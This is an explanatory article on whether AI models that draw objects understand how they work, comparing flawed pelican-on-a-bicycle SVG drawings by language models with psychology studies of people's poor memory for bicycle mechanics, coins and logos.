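# Do generative models understand the objects they depict? Surface features and functional knowledge

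## What it takes to know how a bicycle works

Generative models are AI systems that learn from very large collections of human-made material and produce text, pictures, video or computer code on request. Many can now draw a familiar object well enough for anyone to recognize it, but the object might not work if someone built it. For example, a model may draw a bicycle with its wheels, saddle and pedals roughly where they belong, but with a frame that stops it from steering. Some people take such a mistake as a sign that the model has learned how bicycles look but not how they work. Others see it as the kind of drawing slip that people also make.

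The programmer Simon Willison asks new language models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle and posts the results under the name simonw. One post (simonw, 2026) shows the attempt by Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Sonnet 5 produces text, so it drew by writing code that lists circles, lines and curves with their coordinates. Its bicycle has two wheels with spokes, a frame of five tubes, a saddle on a post, handlebars, and a crank with a pedal on the end. Below the code, the model described the scene, with the pelican placed "as if pedaling and steering the bicycle".

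Nobody could ride the bicycle in this picture. Two of the frame's tubes run straight to the hub of the front wheel, so the wheel cannot turn left or right. There is no chain, so the pedal drives nothing. The foot closest to the pedal is 25 units above it, in a picture 300 units high.

It is therefore hard to say what Sonnet 5 knew about bicycles. It knew most of the surface features, the visible properties by which people recognise an object, such as two wheels or a long beak. It is unclear whether it had functional knowledge, which means knowing what each part does and how the parts must connect for the object to work.

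Newer models draw better bicycles. Sonnet 5.5, which came out three months after Sonnet 5, drew one with a correct frame and a chain in the right place, according to Willison (2026) in *163 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*, a running log of these drawings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also drew good bicycles in November. But the fault has not disappeared. On 23 November Willison wrote that the bicycle drawn by GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.ai, "doesn't look like it would steer". Even a correct drawing does not prove that a model knows how a bicycle works, since it might reproduce a shape it has seen thousands of times without knowing what the chain is for.

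### From the foot to the road

The rider's foot presses on a pedal at the end of a crank, a short lever that turns on an axle at the lowest point of the frame. A toothed wheel called the chainring turns with the crank. Its teeth catch the links of the chain and pull the upper run forward. The chain passes round a smaller toothed wheel, the rear sprocket, on the hub of the rear wheel, so the pull turns that wheel. The tyre pushes backward on the road, and friction pushes the bicycle forward. On most bicycles, a ratchet in the hub lets the wheel keep turning when the rider stops pedalling.

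The numbers of teeth fix how far one turn of the pedals carries the rider. Take a chainring with 44 teeth, a sprocket with 16, and a wheel that measures 2.1 metres round the tyre. One turn of the chainring pulls 44 links of chain forward. The same 44 links have to pass over the sprocket, and every 16 of them turn it once:

44 ÷ 16 = 2.75 turns of the wheel

2.75 × 2.1 m = 5.775 m, or about 5.8 metres per turn of the pedals

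A chainring with 22 teeth would halve the distance to about 2.9 metres. The rider would also need to push only about half as hard, which is why people change to a low gear on a hill.

The front wheel steers, so it has to pivot separately from the frame. It sits in a fork, and the top of the fork continues as a tube that passes up through the head tube, a short tube at the very front of the frame, and turns there on bearings. The handlebars clamp on above. The fork alone connects the wheel to the frame, and no tube of the frame reaches the front hub. Riders need the pivot even on a straight road, because they balance by turning the bars slightly towards the side on which they are starting to fall, which brings the wheels back under their weight. If someone welded the fork to the frame, the rider could not take corners and the bicycle would soon tip over.

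The frame holds the other parts at fixed distances from one another. On the usual diamond frame, the seat tube connects the saddle to the crank axle, which keeps the pedals within reach of the rider's legs. Two thin tubes, the chainstays, hold the rear hub at a fixed distance behind the cranks. If that distance could change, the chain would go slack and fall off. Two more tubes, the seatstays, run from the rear hub up towards the saddle and complete a triangle, which cannot change shape unless a tube bends or breaks. The top tube runs forward from below the saddle and the down tube runs forward from the cranks, and together they hold the head tube steady against shocks from the front wheel.

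Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro put all of this into a drawing in February 2026, four months before Sonnet 5's attempt. In the code that simonw (2026) posted in *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the fork is the only tube that reaches the front hub. The fork and the head tube lie on one straight line, as they must for the fork to turn inside the head tube, and the chain loops round the chainring and the rear hub. The notes that the model produced while working list the top tube, down tube, seat tube, chainstays, seatstays, head tube and fork.

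### The pelican's beak

The pelican in Willison's request also has a working mechanism, its pouch. The pouch is a bag of stretchy skin slung between the two long, thin, flexible bones of the lower jaw, which meet at the tip of the beak. When the bird pushes its open beak into the water, the bones bow outward and the pouch fills with water and sometimes fish. The upper jaw then closes over the pouch. The bird tips its beak down and presses the pouch against its breast so that the water runs out at the edges, then lifts its head and swallows.

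A drawing therefore has to show a slim upper jaw, a separate lower jaw, and a pouch that hangs from the lower jaw and runs back to the throat. A pouch that hung from the upper jaw might look much the same at a glance, but it would lie across the mouth and couldn't scoop anything. Sonnet 5 drew an upper beak with a shallow sliver directly beneath it, which it labelled as the pouch. It drew no lower jaw to carry the pouch, though a generous viewer could take the sliver for the jaw itself. GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, got the anatomy right in the label for its drawing, "Pouch (lower beak)", which Willison (2026) quotes from the model's code in *155 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*.

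### Parts and relations

One can describe an object like a bicycle by listing its parts or by giving the relations between them: the chain *drives* the rear wheel, the fork *turns on* the frame, the saddle *is fixed to* the frame. In *Sketches of Bicycles*, the blogger jefftk (2013) asked friends and family to sketch a bicycle. They knew the parts, but most of them had no good idea how the parts fit together. Drawing a bicycle exposes this gap because the person has to place both ends of every tube, while a speaker can mention a frame and a chain without saying where either one goes.

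The models' own lists of parts fit this picture. Sonnet 5 described its bicycle as having wheels, a frame, a seat, handlebars and pedals. Z.ai's GLM-5 planned its drawing around the same five parts (simonw, 2026, *GLM 5*), as did Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model from Google that simonw (2026) tried in April. A DeepSeek model had included the same five a year earlier in a summary it wrote for simonw (2025). None of the four lists has a fork or a chain, whose only function is to connect other parts and which a viewer hardly misses. Four drawings are too few to establish a rule, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got the bicycle right, did include the chain and the fork in its notes.

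Sonnet 5's bicycle scores well on its parts but badly on how they relate to each other. It has wheels, a frame, a saddle, handlebars, a crank and a pedal, and lacks only a chain, which many people also leave out of quick sketches.

| Relation in a working bicycle | In Sonnet 5's drawing | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The saddle is fixed to the frame | Yes | A rider could sit down |
| The rear wheel turns on the frame | Yes | The wheel could roll |
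| The crank turns on the frame | Yes | The pedal could go round |
| The crank drives the rear wheel | No, there is no chain | Pedalling moves nothing |
| The fork turns in the head tube | No, there is no head tube | The handlebars have no bearing to turn in |
| The fork alone holds the front hub | No, two tubes of the frame end there | The front wheel cannot steer |
| The foot pushes the pedal | No, both feet hang above it | The bird cannot pedal |

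That makes six parts out of seven and three relations out of seven. These totals are only an aid to the reader, since adding the brakes and the spokes to the list would change them. A flat line drawing also leaves some relations ambiguous, because a line that ends at a hub could represent a tube welded there or one that turns on a bearing. Here, however, two frame tubes are attached to the front axle, so the wheel could not steer under any interpretation.

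The other models drew much the same parts but made different mistakes in connecting them. GLM-5 drew a proper fork but ran two more tubes to the front hub, which again locks the steering. Gemma's front wheel touches nothing. Gemma had planned a tube from the pedals to that wheel, which would also have locked the steering, but left it out of the finished code.

### A working test

Functional knowledge needs a test that does not depend on drawing. One practical test is to ask what would happen if someone moved, removed or changed a part. The radio station WWNO (2015) asked two questions of this kind in passing when reporting on a study in which people had to pick out the usual position of a bicycle's chain: how would one steer if the chain ran round the pedals and the front wheel, and what good would pedalling do if it ran round the pedals and no wheel? A person who can answer such questions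 can rule out the wrong pictures without remembering what a bicycle looks like.

The psychologist Rebecca Lawson's error categories in *The Science of Cycology* follow the same logic. She counted only mistakes that would badly impair a real bicycle: a frame that joins the two wheels, pedals placed where they cannot work the chain, and a chain that does not run round the pedals and the back wheel. She did not count wobbly lines. One participant commented, "I did not think long enough about the front wheel turning". That person seems to have known that the wheel must turn but not to have used this knowledge while drawing.

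The test also catches cases that a comparison with a standard picture would get wrong. Lawson's participants sometimes drew the pedals on the front wheel. That is an error for a modern bicycle, but a machine built that way can work, as children's tricycles and nineteenth-century penny-farthings did. Someone with functional knowledge can explain how the change would affect the ride. Without a chainring and sprocket, each turn of the pedals turns the wheel once, so a rider with a wheel 2.1 metres round would travel 2.1 metres per turn instead of 5.8. Penny-farthings had enormous front wheels to increase this distance.

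Understanding how a bicycle works comes in degrees. It takes little understanding to see that a bicycle without a chain will still roll downhill and steer, more to work out what a smaller chainring does, and still more to recognize that painting the frame green doesn't affect how it works. A correct answer to a common question can come from memory, so questions about unfamiliar changes are better tests. Philosophers have proposed stricter conditions for understanding than answering such questions correctly.

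### The kinds of model

A *large language model* (LLM) is a network trained to predict text, one small piece at a time. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. Because code is text, an LLM can write it, including code that draws pictures.

*SVG* is a text format that describes a picture as shapes with coordinates. For instance, the front wheel in Sonnet 5's drawing is a circle of radius 40, centred 280 units from the left edge and 220 from the top. An LLM normally writes SVG without access to the rendered picture, so it has to choose numbers that make the end of one tube meet the end of another.

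An *image generator* produces pixels from a text prompt. Many use diffusion, starting with random noise and removing it step by step until a picture matching the prompt remains. This process doesn't require a list of parts or coordinates, so a researcher can't look up where a tube ends and has to judge from the finished image.

A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. It can look at its own drawing once a program has turned the code into an image. *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle* (Willison, 2025) describes an experiment in which Robert Glaser let several models look at their drawings and redraw them until they rated the result satisfactory. After four rounds, Claude Opus 4.1's picture had gained more spokes, visible pedals, a water bottle and a basket of fish, nearly all of them extra parts.

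Products often combine these types. In July 2026 Willison asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, an LLM, for an animated pelican on a bicycle. Sol got its pictures by sending prompts to a separate image generator. A crooked frame in a picture made that way could come from either model.

Any of these systems might have a *world model*, an internal representation of how things are arranged and behave that the system can use to predict what would happen. Someone who pictures the chain coming off and sees that the cranks would spin freely is using one. A store of true sentences about bicycles is not enough, because a world model must also predict how arrangements that nobody has described would behave.

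### Producing, recognising, explaining, predicting

Four kinds of task provide evidence of functional knowledge, and doing well on one does not guarantee doing well on another. In a production task, the person or model makes or draws the object. In a recognition task, they pick out the correct version or spot an error. In an explanation task, they say in words what the parts do, and in a prediction task, they answer the what-if questions of the working test. Riding a bicycle requires little of any of these abilities because, as jefftk points out, a rider does not have to memorise how the machine works.

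In Willison's transcripts, models perform unevenly across these tasks. When Willison had Sonnet 5 describe its own picture of a pelican, the model identified the bird as a goose, even though it had drawn a pouch, or at least a shape it called a pouch. The result does not show whether the drawing or the model's image recognition was at fault.

The DeepSeek model described the bicycle better than it drew it. Its summary for simonw mentions a "classic diamond frame design", the correct name for the usual frame. But the frame in the code is an open zigzag whose ends miss both wheel hubs by 30 units, and the seat is in front of the handlebars. Using the correct name also doesn't show that the model could explain how the frame works. It may have picked up the phrase from bicycle advertisements, and the transcript contains no question that would test whether it understood the frame, such as what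 would happen to the rider if the down tube were missing.

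## Experiments on what people know about everyday objects

People also draw bicycles that nobody could ride, and Lawson (2006) measured how often. Most people have only *peripheral knowledge* of bicycles, meaning what they have picked up without studying, making or repairing one. Lawson wanted to know how much functional knowledge that includes. She chose the bicycle because it is familiar and all its main parts are visible. An NPR Illinois article about her study (2015) described its mechanism as "straightforward and on display". Among her participants who rarely or never cycled, 97% had learned to ride and 45% owned a bicycle.

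### Lawson's bicycle test

Each participant received a sketch of a bicycle without the pedals, the chain and the main parts of the frame, and had to draw them in. Below the sketch were three multiple-choice questions, each with four small pictures. Participants had to circle the picture that showed the usual position of the frame, then do the same for the pedals and the chain. They also rated their knowledge of how bicycles work from 1 (little or nothing) to 7 (thorough), once before the test and once after it. All this took five to ten minutes.

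Lawson scored the drawings for mistakes in the frame, pedals and chain that would disable a real bicycle. Frame errors joined the two wheels, which would lock the steering. Pedal errors included drawing the pedals apart from the chain or on the hub of a wheel, where a rider could hardly reach them. In most chain errors, the chain looped round both wheels. Such a chain would have to stretch for the rider to steer, but steel chains barely stretch, so it would hold the front wheel straight or come off.

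She tested four groups. The table gives the percentage of each group that made an error, first when drawing and then when choosing among pictures.

| Group | Frame | Pedals | Chain | At least one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 non-experts | 12 / 26 | 7 / 4 | 36 / 28 | 44 / 40 |
| 94 non-experts told to think about function | 23 / 46 | 11 / 5 | 50 / 43 | 60 / 55 |
| 68 cycling experts | 3 / 7 | 4 / 1 | 6 / 9 | 9 / 13 |
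| 58 non-experts with a real bicycle in view | 2 / 7 | 3 / 0 | 12 / 5 | 16 / 12 |

The multiple-choice questions tested whether people knew the right answer but could not draw it. In the first group, 44% made at least one error when drawing and 40% still made one when they only had to circle a picture, so clumsy drawing explains little of the result. The two totals are not quite comparable, however. People made slightly fewer chain and pedal errors when choosing pictures, but more than twice as many frame errors. Lawson explains that many people were so unsure about the frame that they left it out of their drawings, which she did not count as an error. The drawings therefore understate how many people did not know where the frame goes.

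The multiple-choice results also show that most people knew something. Only about 1.6% of people would get all three questions right by guessing (¼ × ¼ × ¼), but 60% of the first group did. Lawson's conclusion that many people have "virtually no understanding of how bicycles work" may fit those who put the chain round both wheels, but it doesn't describe the typical participant in that group.

Lawson used the second group to test whether people made errors because they were trying to draw a nice picture and never thought about whether the bicycle would work. She told them that wobbly lines did not matter, and asked them to think about what the pedals and chain do, why the frame has its shape and how one steers. Despite this hint, which she called "heavy and rather patronising", the second group made more errors than the first.

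The second group had a higher share of women, 74% against 54% in the first, and women made many more errors than men. This accounts for most of the rise from 44% to 60%. If men and women in the second group had made drawing errors at the same rates as in the first, about 54% of the group would have made at least one. Thinking about function therefore probably did not make people worse.

The cycling experts made far fewer errors. Lawson recruited 31 of them at the annual meeting of a cycling campaign and most of the others through cycling and caving clubs, and 88% of the experts cycled at least once a week. Their results rule out the possibility that the sheet was confusing or the task too hard. Lawson had hoped to separate the effects of riding and repairing, but most people who cycled a lot also did basic repairs, so it is less clear where the experts' knowledge came from.

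The last group, non-experts who could look at a real bicycle while they filled in the sheet, did about as well as the experts. They came from the same population as the first group, so the first group probably understood the instructions, could draw well enough and were willing to make an effort. The result is much weaker evidence about functional knowledge, because someone can copy a chain from the pedals to the back wheel without any idea of what it is for.

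### The gap between men and women

Lawson found an unexpected sex difference, which was one of the largest effects in her data. In the first group, 65% of the women and 22% of the men made at least one drawing error. In the second, 75% of the women and 25% of the men did. Among the cycling experts, 28% of the women made a drawing error and none of the men did.

Men may have made fewer errors because they had more experience with bicycles. In Lawson's questionnaire, they reported slightly more cycling than women in the two non-expert groups, and more repairs in all three groups. But Lawson found no reliable difference in errors between non-expert men and expert women, although those women cycled much more and had done about as many repairs. Current experience therefore can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is weak, since it includes only 18 expert women. Men may also have spent more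 time with bicycles as boys than their later habits suggest.

Lawson also considered whether men understand objects better in general, because of upbringing or for innate reasons. She found no clear sex difference in similar tests with rowing boats and cranes, which counts against that idea, but the cause remains unsettled.

### Gimini's remembered bicycles

For his project *Velocipedia*, the designer Gianluca Gimini asked people to draw a bicycle from memory, then turned some of the sketches into realistic pictures of finished bicycles. According to the art magazine Hyperallergic, Gimini was in awe of the variety and thought that no single designer could invent so many new bicycles in a hundred lifetimes. The magazine's writer also drew a bicycle from memory and took a minute to notice that it had no pedals.

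Gimini's pictures show that an object can have realistic surface features even when its design reflects a poor understanding of how it works. A bicycle with an impossible frame can pass for a shop product if it has shiny paint and proper tyres, until the viewer considers how it would steer. The pictures cannot be used to estimate how common each mistake is, because Gimini chose which sketches to render and did not score the drawings against fixed criteria. He also did not give people a second task to distinguish ignorance from haste.

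### The illusion of explanatory depth

Lawson's study grew out of *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), by the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. They found that people overestimate their ability to explain how something works until they try, and named this the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

Their procedure had several steps, which *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later article on the illusion, sets out:

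1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of these items, in which each step had to cause the next.
4. They answered a question about each mechanism that they could get right only if they understood it, and then read an expert's explanation.
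5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before. To test whether people are simply overconfident about everything, Rozenblit and Keil ran variations with other kinds of knowledge: facts such as the names of capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, and the plots of films. People overestimated themselves most on devices and other causal systems. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) report in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* that the illusion was absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and stories.

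Participants might also have given high ratings at first because they didn't expect anyone to check. Rozenblit and Keil therefore warned some of them that a test would follow. The warning made the drop in ratings smaller but did not remove it, according to a passage of their paper quoted in the Skeptophilia blog post *The illusion of understanding*.

Rozenblit and Keil thought the illusion would be especially strong for objects with visible parts. When people can see how the pieces of a can opener fit together, they may mistake this for understanding how it opens a can. A computer's working parts are hidden, so people have less reason to think they understand how it works.

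Part of the effect may come from the wording of the question. Someone who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know which button to press. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) examines whether people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts interact, and found that people claimed less understanding when the question was plainly about the mechanism. Some of the drop that Rozenblit and Keil saw could therefore reflect people realising what the question meant. The training on the scale should have limited this, since it gave participants examples of deep understanding.

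The ratings Lawson collected are weak evidence for the illusion, although *Understanding, fast and shallow* lists her among the researchers who have reported it. Her first group rated their knowledge at 4.6 before the test and 4.5 after it, and her second group at 4.2 and 4.0. Neither drop was statistically significant. The experts' ratings rose from 5.4 to 5.6. One likely reason is that participants never had to write an explanation and did not learn the right answers, so someone who confidently drew the chain round both wheels had no reason to feel less sure afterwards.

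Her participants' ratings do show how poorly people judge their own knowledge. Those who gave themselves higher ratings tended to make fewer errors, but the correlation in the first group was only −0.43, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in errors.

Later researchers have found the illusion in children as well as adults, and for mental disorders as well as devices, although it was smaller for the disorders. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) found that people also lower their rating of how well they understand one phenomenon after trying to explain an unrelated one. If failing to explain a zip makes someone less sure they understand speedometers, the drop cannot come only from discovering a gap in their knowledge of speedometers. They seem to have learned something more general about the quality of their explanations.

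One extension of this work failed to replicate. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people took more moderate political positions after trying to explain how a policy would work. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio describe preregistered replications with 306, 405 and 343 people, in which none of the key effects was statistically significant. This failure does not cast doubt on the original finding about devices, because it concerns only the illusion's effect on people's politics.

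### Pennies, dimes and logos

People may misplace a bicycle's chain simply because they remember few details of anything they see every day. In a classic 1979 study, Raymond Nickerson and Marilyn Jager Adams had 20 Americans draw a penny from memory. On average, they put only 39% of the coin's features in the right place. People also had trouble recognising the correct layout, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Apple of the Mind's Eye*.

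The penny study did not show whether people forget the details or never learn them. Marmie, Rully and Healy (1993), in *On the Long-Term Retention of Studied and Unstudied U.S. Coins*, tried to find out with 32 students at the University of Colorado. Each student drew a penny from memory. They also studied an unfamiliar coin, a 1941 dime, for one minute. Some drew the dime from memory immediately and again a week later, while the others drew it only after a week.

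The researchers scored nine features on each coin, such as the date, the portrait and the motto, and scored every drawing twice. A feature counted under the lenient method if it appeared anywhere in the drawing, and under the strict method only if it was also in the right position.

| Coin | Features included | Features included and in the right place |
|---|---|---|
| Penny, handled for years | 61% | 29% |
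| Dime, studied for one minute | 81% | 69% |

Students remembered the dime better after one minute of deliberate study than they remembered the penny after years of handling it, even when they first drew the dime a week later. The comparison slightly disadvantages the penny, because half of the students looked at one after the first session, and a penny has the same kinds of features as the dime. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that people never properly learn a penny's layout.

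The two scoring methods also separate knowledge of parts from knowledge of their arrangement. Students were much better at remembering that a penny has a date and a motto than at remembering where these go. They also forgot positions faster. Among students who drew the dime twice, the share of features they included fell from 88% to 76% over the week, while the share they also placed correctly fell from 84% to 54%. The same may be true of a person who remembers that a bicycle has a chain but not where it runs.

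Logos give similar results. Alan Castel and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles asked 85 students to draw the Apple logo. Only one drew it correctly, and fewer than half could pick it out from slightly altered versions, according to PsyPost's *85 college students tried to draw the Apple logo from memory*. Students who used Apple products did no better than those who used PCs.

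A penny would buy just as much if the portrait faced the other way, and a computer would work the same if the bite were on the left side of the apple, so people have no practical reason to remember these details. But a bicycle won't move unless its chain is in the right place, so people can work out the chain's position instead of memorising it.

This may be why people did better on the bicycle than on the logo, although the tests are too different for a precise comparison. In Lawson's first group, 60% chose all three correct pictures. But if people routinely learned how the objects around them work, far fewer than 40% should have failed, and they should not have needed practice at looking. That practice did not help much either. The older participants in Lawson's two non-expert groups had seen bicycles for about three decades longer than the younger ones but knew no more about where the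 parts go. Among women with an average age of 18, 71% made drawing errors, as did 71% of women with an average age of 47. The figures for younger and older men were 21% and 24%.

### The world as an outside memory

People may not store such information because they seldom need to. The psychologist Kevin O'Regan suggested in 1992 that people use the world as an "outside memory". A cyclist, for example, can look at the bicycle to see where the chain runs instead of remembering it.

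Lawson tested O'Regan's idea with her last group, the non-experts who could see a bicycle. Their error rates were low, as the idea predicts. But almost any theory predicts that people can copy something in front of them, so this result is only weak evidence for his idea over others. In a harder test, people would look at the bicycle and say what would happen if the chain ran somewhere else. If people use the world as a substitute for stored understanding, and not just for a stored picture, seeing the bicycle should help them answer.

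One participant in this group had a bicycle to look at but wrote, "I realised I knew more about bicycles than I thought", apparently crediting the result to memory. Others recognised that looking had helped. If people often fail to notice how much they rely on looking, that would also help explain why they overrate their understanding of objects with visible parts.

The same confusion could arise with other outside sources. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system. On that view, the illusion of explanatory depth will grow as such sources become easier to use. The experiments with bicycles and zips do not test this prediction.

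Outside memory also works better for some objects than for others. The design researcher Donald Norman gives the example of people who turn a thermostat all the way up because they think the room will heat faster. An ordinary thermostat only keeps the heating on until the room reaches the chosen temperature, so a higher setting doesn't have that effect. People can't see this from the dial, so they make up their own theory. Lawson found her results more surprising than Norman's because a bicycle's working parts are all visible.

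### Similarity and causal theories

Lawson also drew a conclusion about what concepts consist of. A concept here is the knowledge that lets a person recognise something as a bicycle and reason about it. Psychologists have two main types of theory about what this knowledge consists of.

According to *similarity-based* theories, people compare a new object with their stored memories of earlier ones. They may store a typical bicycle, which psychologists call a prototype, or many particular bicycles, called exemplars. If the new object is similar enough, they count it as a bicycle, and they do not need to know why bicycles have chains to do this.

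According to *explanation-based* theories, a concept also contains a small causal theory of why its features go together. A bicycle has pedals so that the rider can turn the chain, and a chain to carry that force to the back wheel. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin developed this view in the 1980s, partly because a list of features does not explain why some similarities matter more than others. Supporters do not usually claim that these causal theories are complete or scientific, but some have made strong claims about them. In 2004, Chaigneau, Barsalou and Sloman wrote that people explore the mechanisms of common artefacts over repeated encounters and come to store causal models of how the artefacts work.

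Lawson's non-experts do not fit that claim. Almost all had learned to ride a bicycle, yet many could not put the chain where it would drive the wheels. The cycling experts' good results are not enough to support the strong version, because it is meant to apply to all concepts, not just the few objects a person knows especially well. Lawson concluded that people probably recognise most things by simple and largely visual information.

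Her evidence for this conclusion is indirect. Nobody in the study had to decide whether something was a bicycle, so it did not measure what people use to make that decision. Lawson acknowledged that the results are also a problem for similarity-based theories. The frame, chain and pedals are large and easy to see, so a person with a good stored picture of a bicycle should have placed them correctly. She answered that the picture can be rough because few things look like a bicycle. Motorbikes have engines and toy scooters have much smaller wheels, so nobody needs to remember the chain to tell a bicycle from either. This is plausible, but it makes similarity-based theories compatible with both good and bad memory for the chain. The errors are therefore clearer evidence against strong causal theories than for similarity-based ones. Lawson called her suggestions speculative and asked for more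 research.

Keil, who helped discover the illusion of explanatory depth, argues that it does not refute explanation-based theories, because shallow causal knowledge can be enough. A person may know only that pedalling somehow drives the wheels, but can still predict that a bicycle with a broken pedal will be hard to ride and one with a torn saddle will be uncomfortable. Storing the full mechanism of every object would burden memory for little benefit. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010), he adds that professional scientists may not be so different from laypeople. Their understanding also has gaps, and science succeeds partly because they have learned to rely on what others understand.

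Lawson's data are compatible with this reply. She thought most people know that turning the pedals drives one or both wheels, but probably little more. The disagreement is partly about how much causal knowledge a concept must contain before it counts as a theory. Knowing that pedals drive wheels is enough to decide whether to buy a bicycle with no pedals, but not to draw a bicycle that would work. A language model also has to draw a working bicycle when Willison asks it for a pelican on a bicycle.

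People can also have the relevant causal knowledge and fail to use it. Lawson, a hobby diver, once offered to fetch three lead weight belts from a boat in a harbour. She put on her own, took one in each hand, slipped into the water and sank to the bottom. She had carried such belts for years and knew that her own was just heavy enough to leave her barely buoyant. She understood immediately what had gone wrong, but had not thought of it beforehand. Some of her participants may likewise have failed to use what they knew when they drew the chain. They might have seen the problem if someone had asked them what would happen to a chain round both wheels when the rider turned the handlebars. The second group received a hint to think about steering in general, but nobody asked them to predict what their own bicycle would do.

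## Drawings that language models write as code

A language model that draws in SVG usually doesn't see the picture its code produces. *Render-in-the-Loop* (2026), a paper about training models to look at their work while they draw, calls the usual method "blind drawing". The model writes the code from beginning to end without going back to change earlier lines, so it can't see that a tube stops short of a wheel and lengthen it, as a participant in Lawson's study could.

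### One wrong number

The bicycle in this table has a correct diamond frame. Each pair of numbers gives a point's distance from the left edge of the picture, then its distance from the top.

| Part | Position |
|---|---|
| Rear wheel | Circle of radius 40 around (100, 200) |
| Front wheel | Circle of radius 40 around (240, 200) |
| Pedal axle | Small circle around (160, 200) |
| Chainstay | (100, 200) to (160, 200) |
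| Seatstay | (100, 200) to (140, 130) |
| Seat tube | (160, 200) to (140, 130) |
| Top tube | (140, 130) to (210, 130) |
| Down tube | (160, 200) to (216, 144) |
| Head tube | (210, 130) to (216, 144) |
| Fork | (216, 144) to (240, 200) |

The rear wheel meets the frame only because the point (100, 200) appears in the wheel, the chainstay and the seatstay. No line of this code attaches them. If the model wrote 70 instead of 100 in the first row, the wheel would move 30 units to the left while the frame stayed where it was, and both stays would end 30 units from the hub. Because the wheel has a radius of 40, the loose ends would lie inside the rim, among the spokes. The picture would still contain every part, and many viewers wouldn't notice the gap, but the frame would no longer hold the rear wheel.

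The DeepSeek drawing from 2025 had a 30-unit gap between the frame and the hub of each wheel. In the code that simonw posted, the model wrote the frame first, with its ends 150 and 350 units from the left edge, and then centred the wheels at 180 and 320. The frame would have reached both hubs if the model had centred the wheels at 150 and 350.

A model can also use accurate coordinates to draw a bicycle that wouldn't work. If the down tube in the example ended at (240, 200), it would meet the front hub exactly and stop the wheel from steering. Sonnet 5's code, also posted by simonw, has this mistake. The two tubes that lock the steering end exactly at the centre of the front wheel, so the code locates the hub correctly but attaches the wrong tubes to it. This is better evidence of a gap in functional knowledge than DeepSeek's drawing, because a model could have learned that a frame holds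 the wheels and still produce a wrong coordinate. It is not proof, since Sonnet 5's drawing may be deliberately simplified, like a small icon.

These matching numbers matter a lot because of how models organise their code. *Structural Evaluation Metrics for SVG Generation via Leave-One-Out Analysis* (2026) compared drawings by six models with the original SVG files for the same kind of picture. The models tended to write one element for each concept, while the original files used outlines that covered several concepts at once. A model's file therefore resembles a list of parts, and only the coordinates show how the parts relate.

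Models have also had trouble working out what a picture looks like from its code. *SVGenius* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on icons of three levels of complexity. In one task, a model received only the code and chose among four answers to a question about the icon's colours, shapes, positions or number of elements. In another, it answered questions about what the icon meant or what people would use it for.

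Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the questions about appearance fell from 80% for simple icons to 33% for complex ones, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. On the questions about meaning, its score fell only from 78% to 71%. The model could often tell what a complex icon was for even when it couldn't tell how the icon's shapes were arranged. The scores for complex icons differ by multiples of 2.2 points, which suggests that each is based on only about 45 questions. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

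### Willison's test since 2024

Willison began the pelican test in October 2024 by giving 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta the same one-line request. Willison chose this subject partly because there were probably no SVG files of it online for a model to have learned from (*Pelicans on a bicycle*, 2024). The early pictures were crude. In one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Willison described "two circles joined by a triangle" and two legs dangling from the bottom of the bird.

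A year later, Willison (2025) reported in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* that few models could give a bicycle the right shape. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the best exception, drawing a bicycle with all the right pieces and a pelican that was clearly pedalling.

In that first year, models that were more capable overall also tended to draw better pelicans, which surprised Willison, who had started the test as a joke. Willison (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* that by July 2026 the connection was "mostly severed". Z.ai's GLM-5.2 drew better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, although Willison did not think it was as capable as Fable. The test also doesn't measure how reliably a model uses software tools in a long conversation, which Willison considered the most important ability of current models. Willison still found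 the test useful for comparing versions of the same model and for checking that a small model has some grasp of geometry.

The drawings improved sharply that autumn. In September, *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (Willison, 2026) compared OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra with the GPT-5.6 models at several reasoning settings, which control how much a model works through a problem before answering. At its lowest setting, Astra produced a better drawing than GPT-5.6 Sol did at any setting. But below its highest setting, Astra still did not reliably put the pelican's legs on both sides of the frame.

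This mistake is easy to make in SVG because the format has no depth, and shapes that come later in the code cover earlier ones. To draw a rider astride a bicycle, the model has to write the far leg first, then the frame, then the near leg. Sonnet 5 wrote both legs after the frame, so both appear on the near side. On a real bicycle the pedals are on opposite sides, and a rider with both legs on one side could not pedal properly. A model might have this knowledge and still write the shapes in the wrong order.

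Willison's comments on later models mention the same few faults:

| Model and date in 2026 | Bicycle | Legs and pedals |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 Preview, 6 October | Frame the right size | Both pedals in front of the frame |
| Muse Wonder (Meta), October | One bar missing | No comment |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | Accurate frame | Feet on the pedals, one on each side |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI), 23 October | Good frame | Feet on the pedals, both legs on one side |
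| GPT-6.1 Terra, 26 October | Correct frame | Feet on the pedals, one on each side |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | Good frame | Legs on the correct sides |
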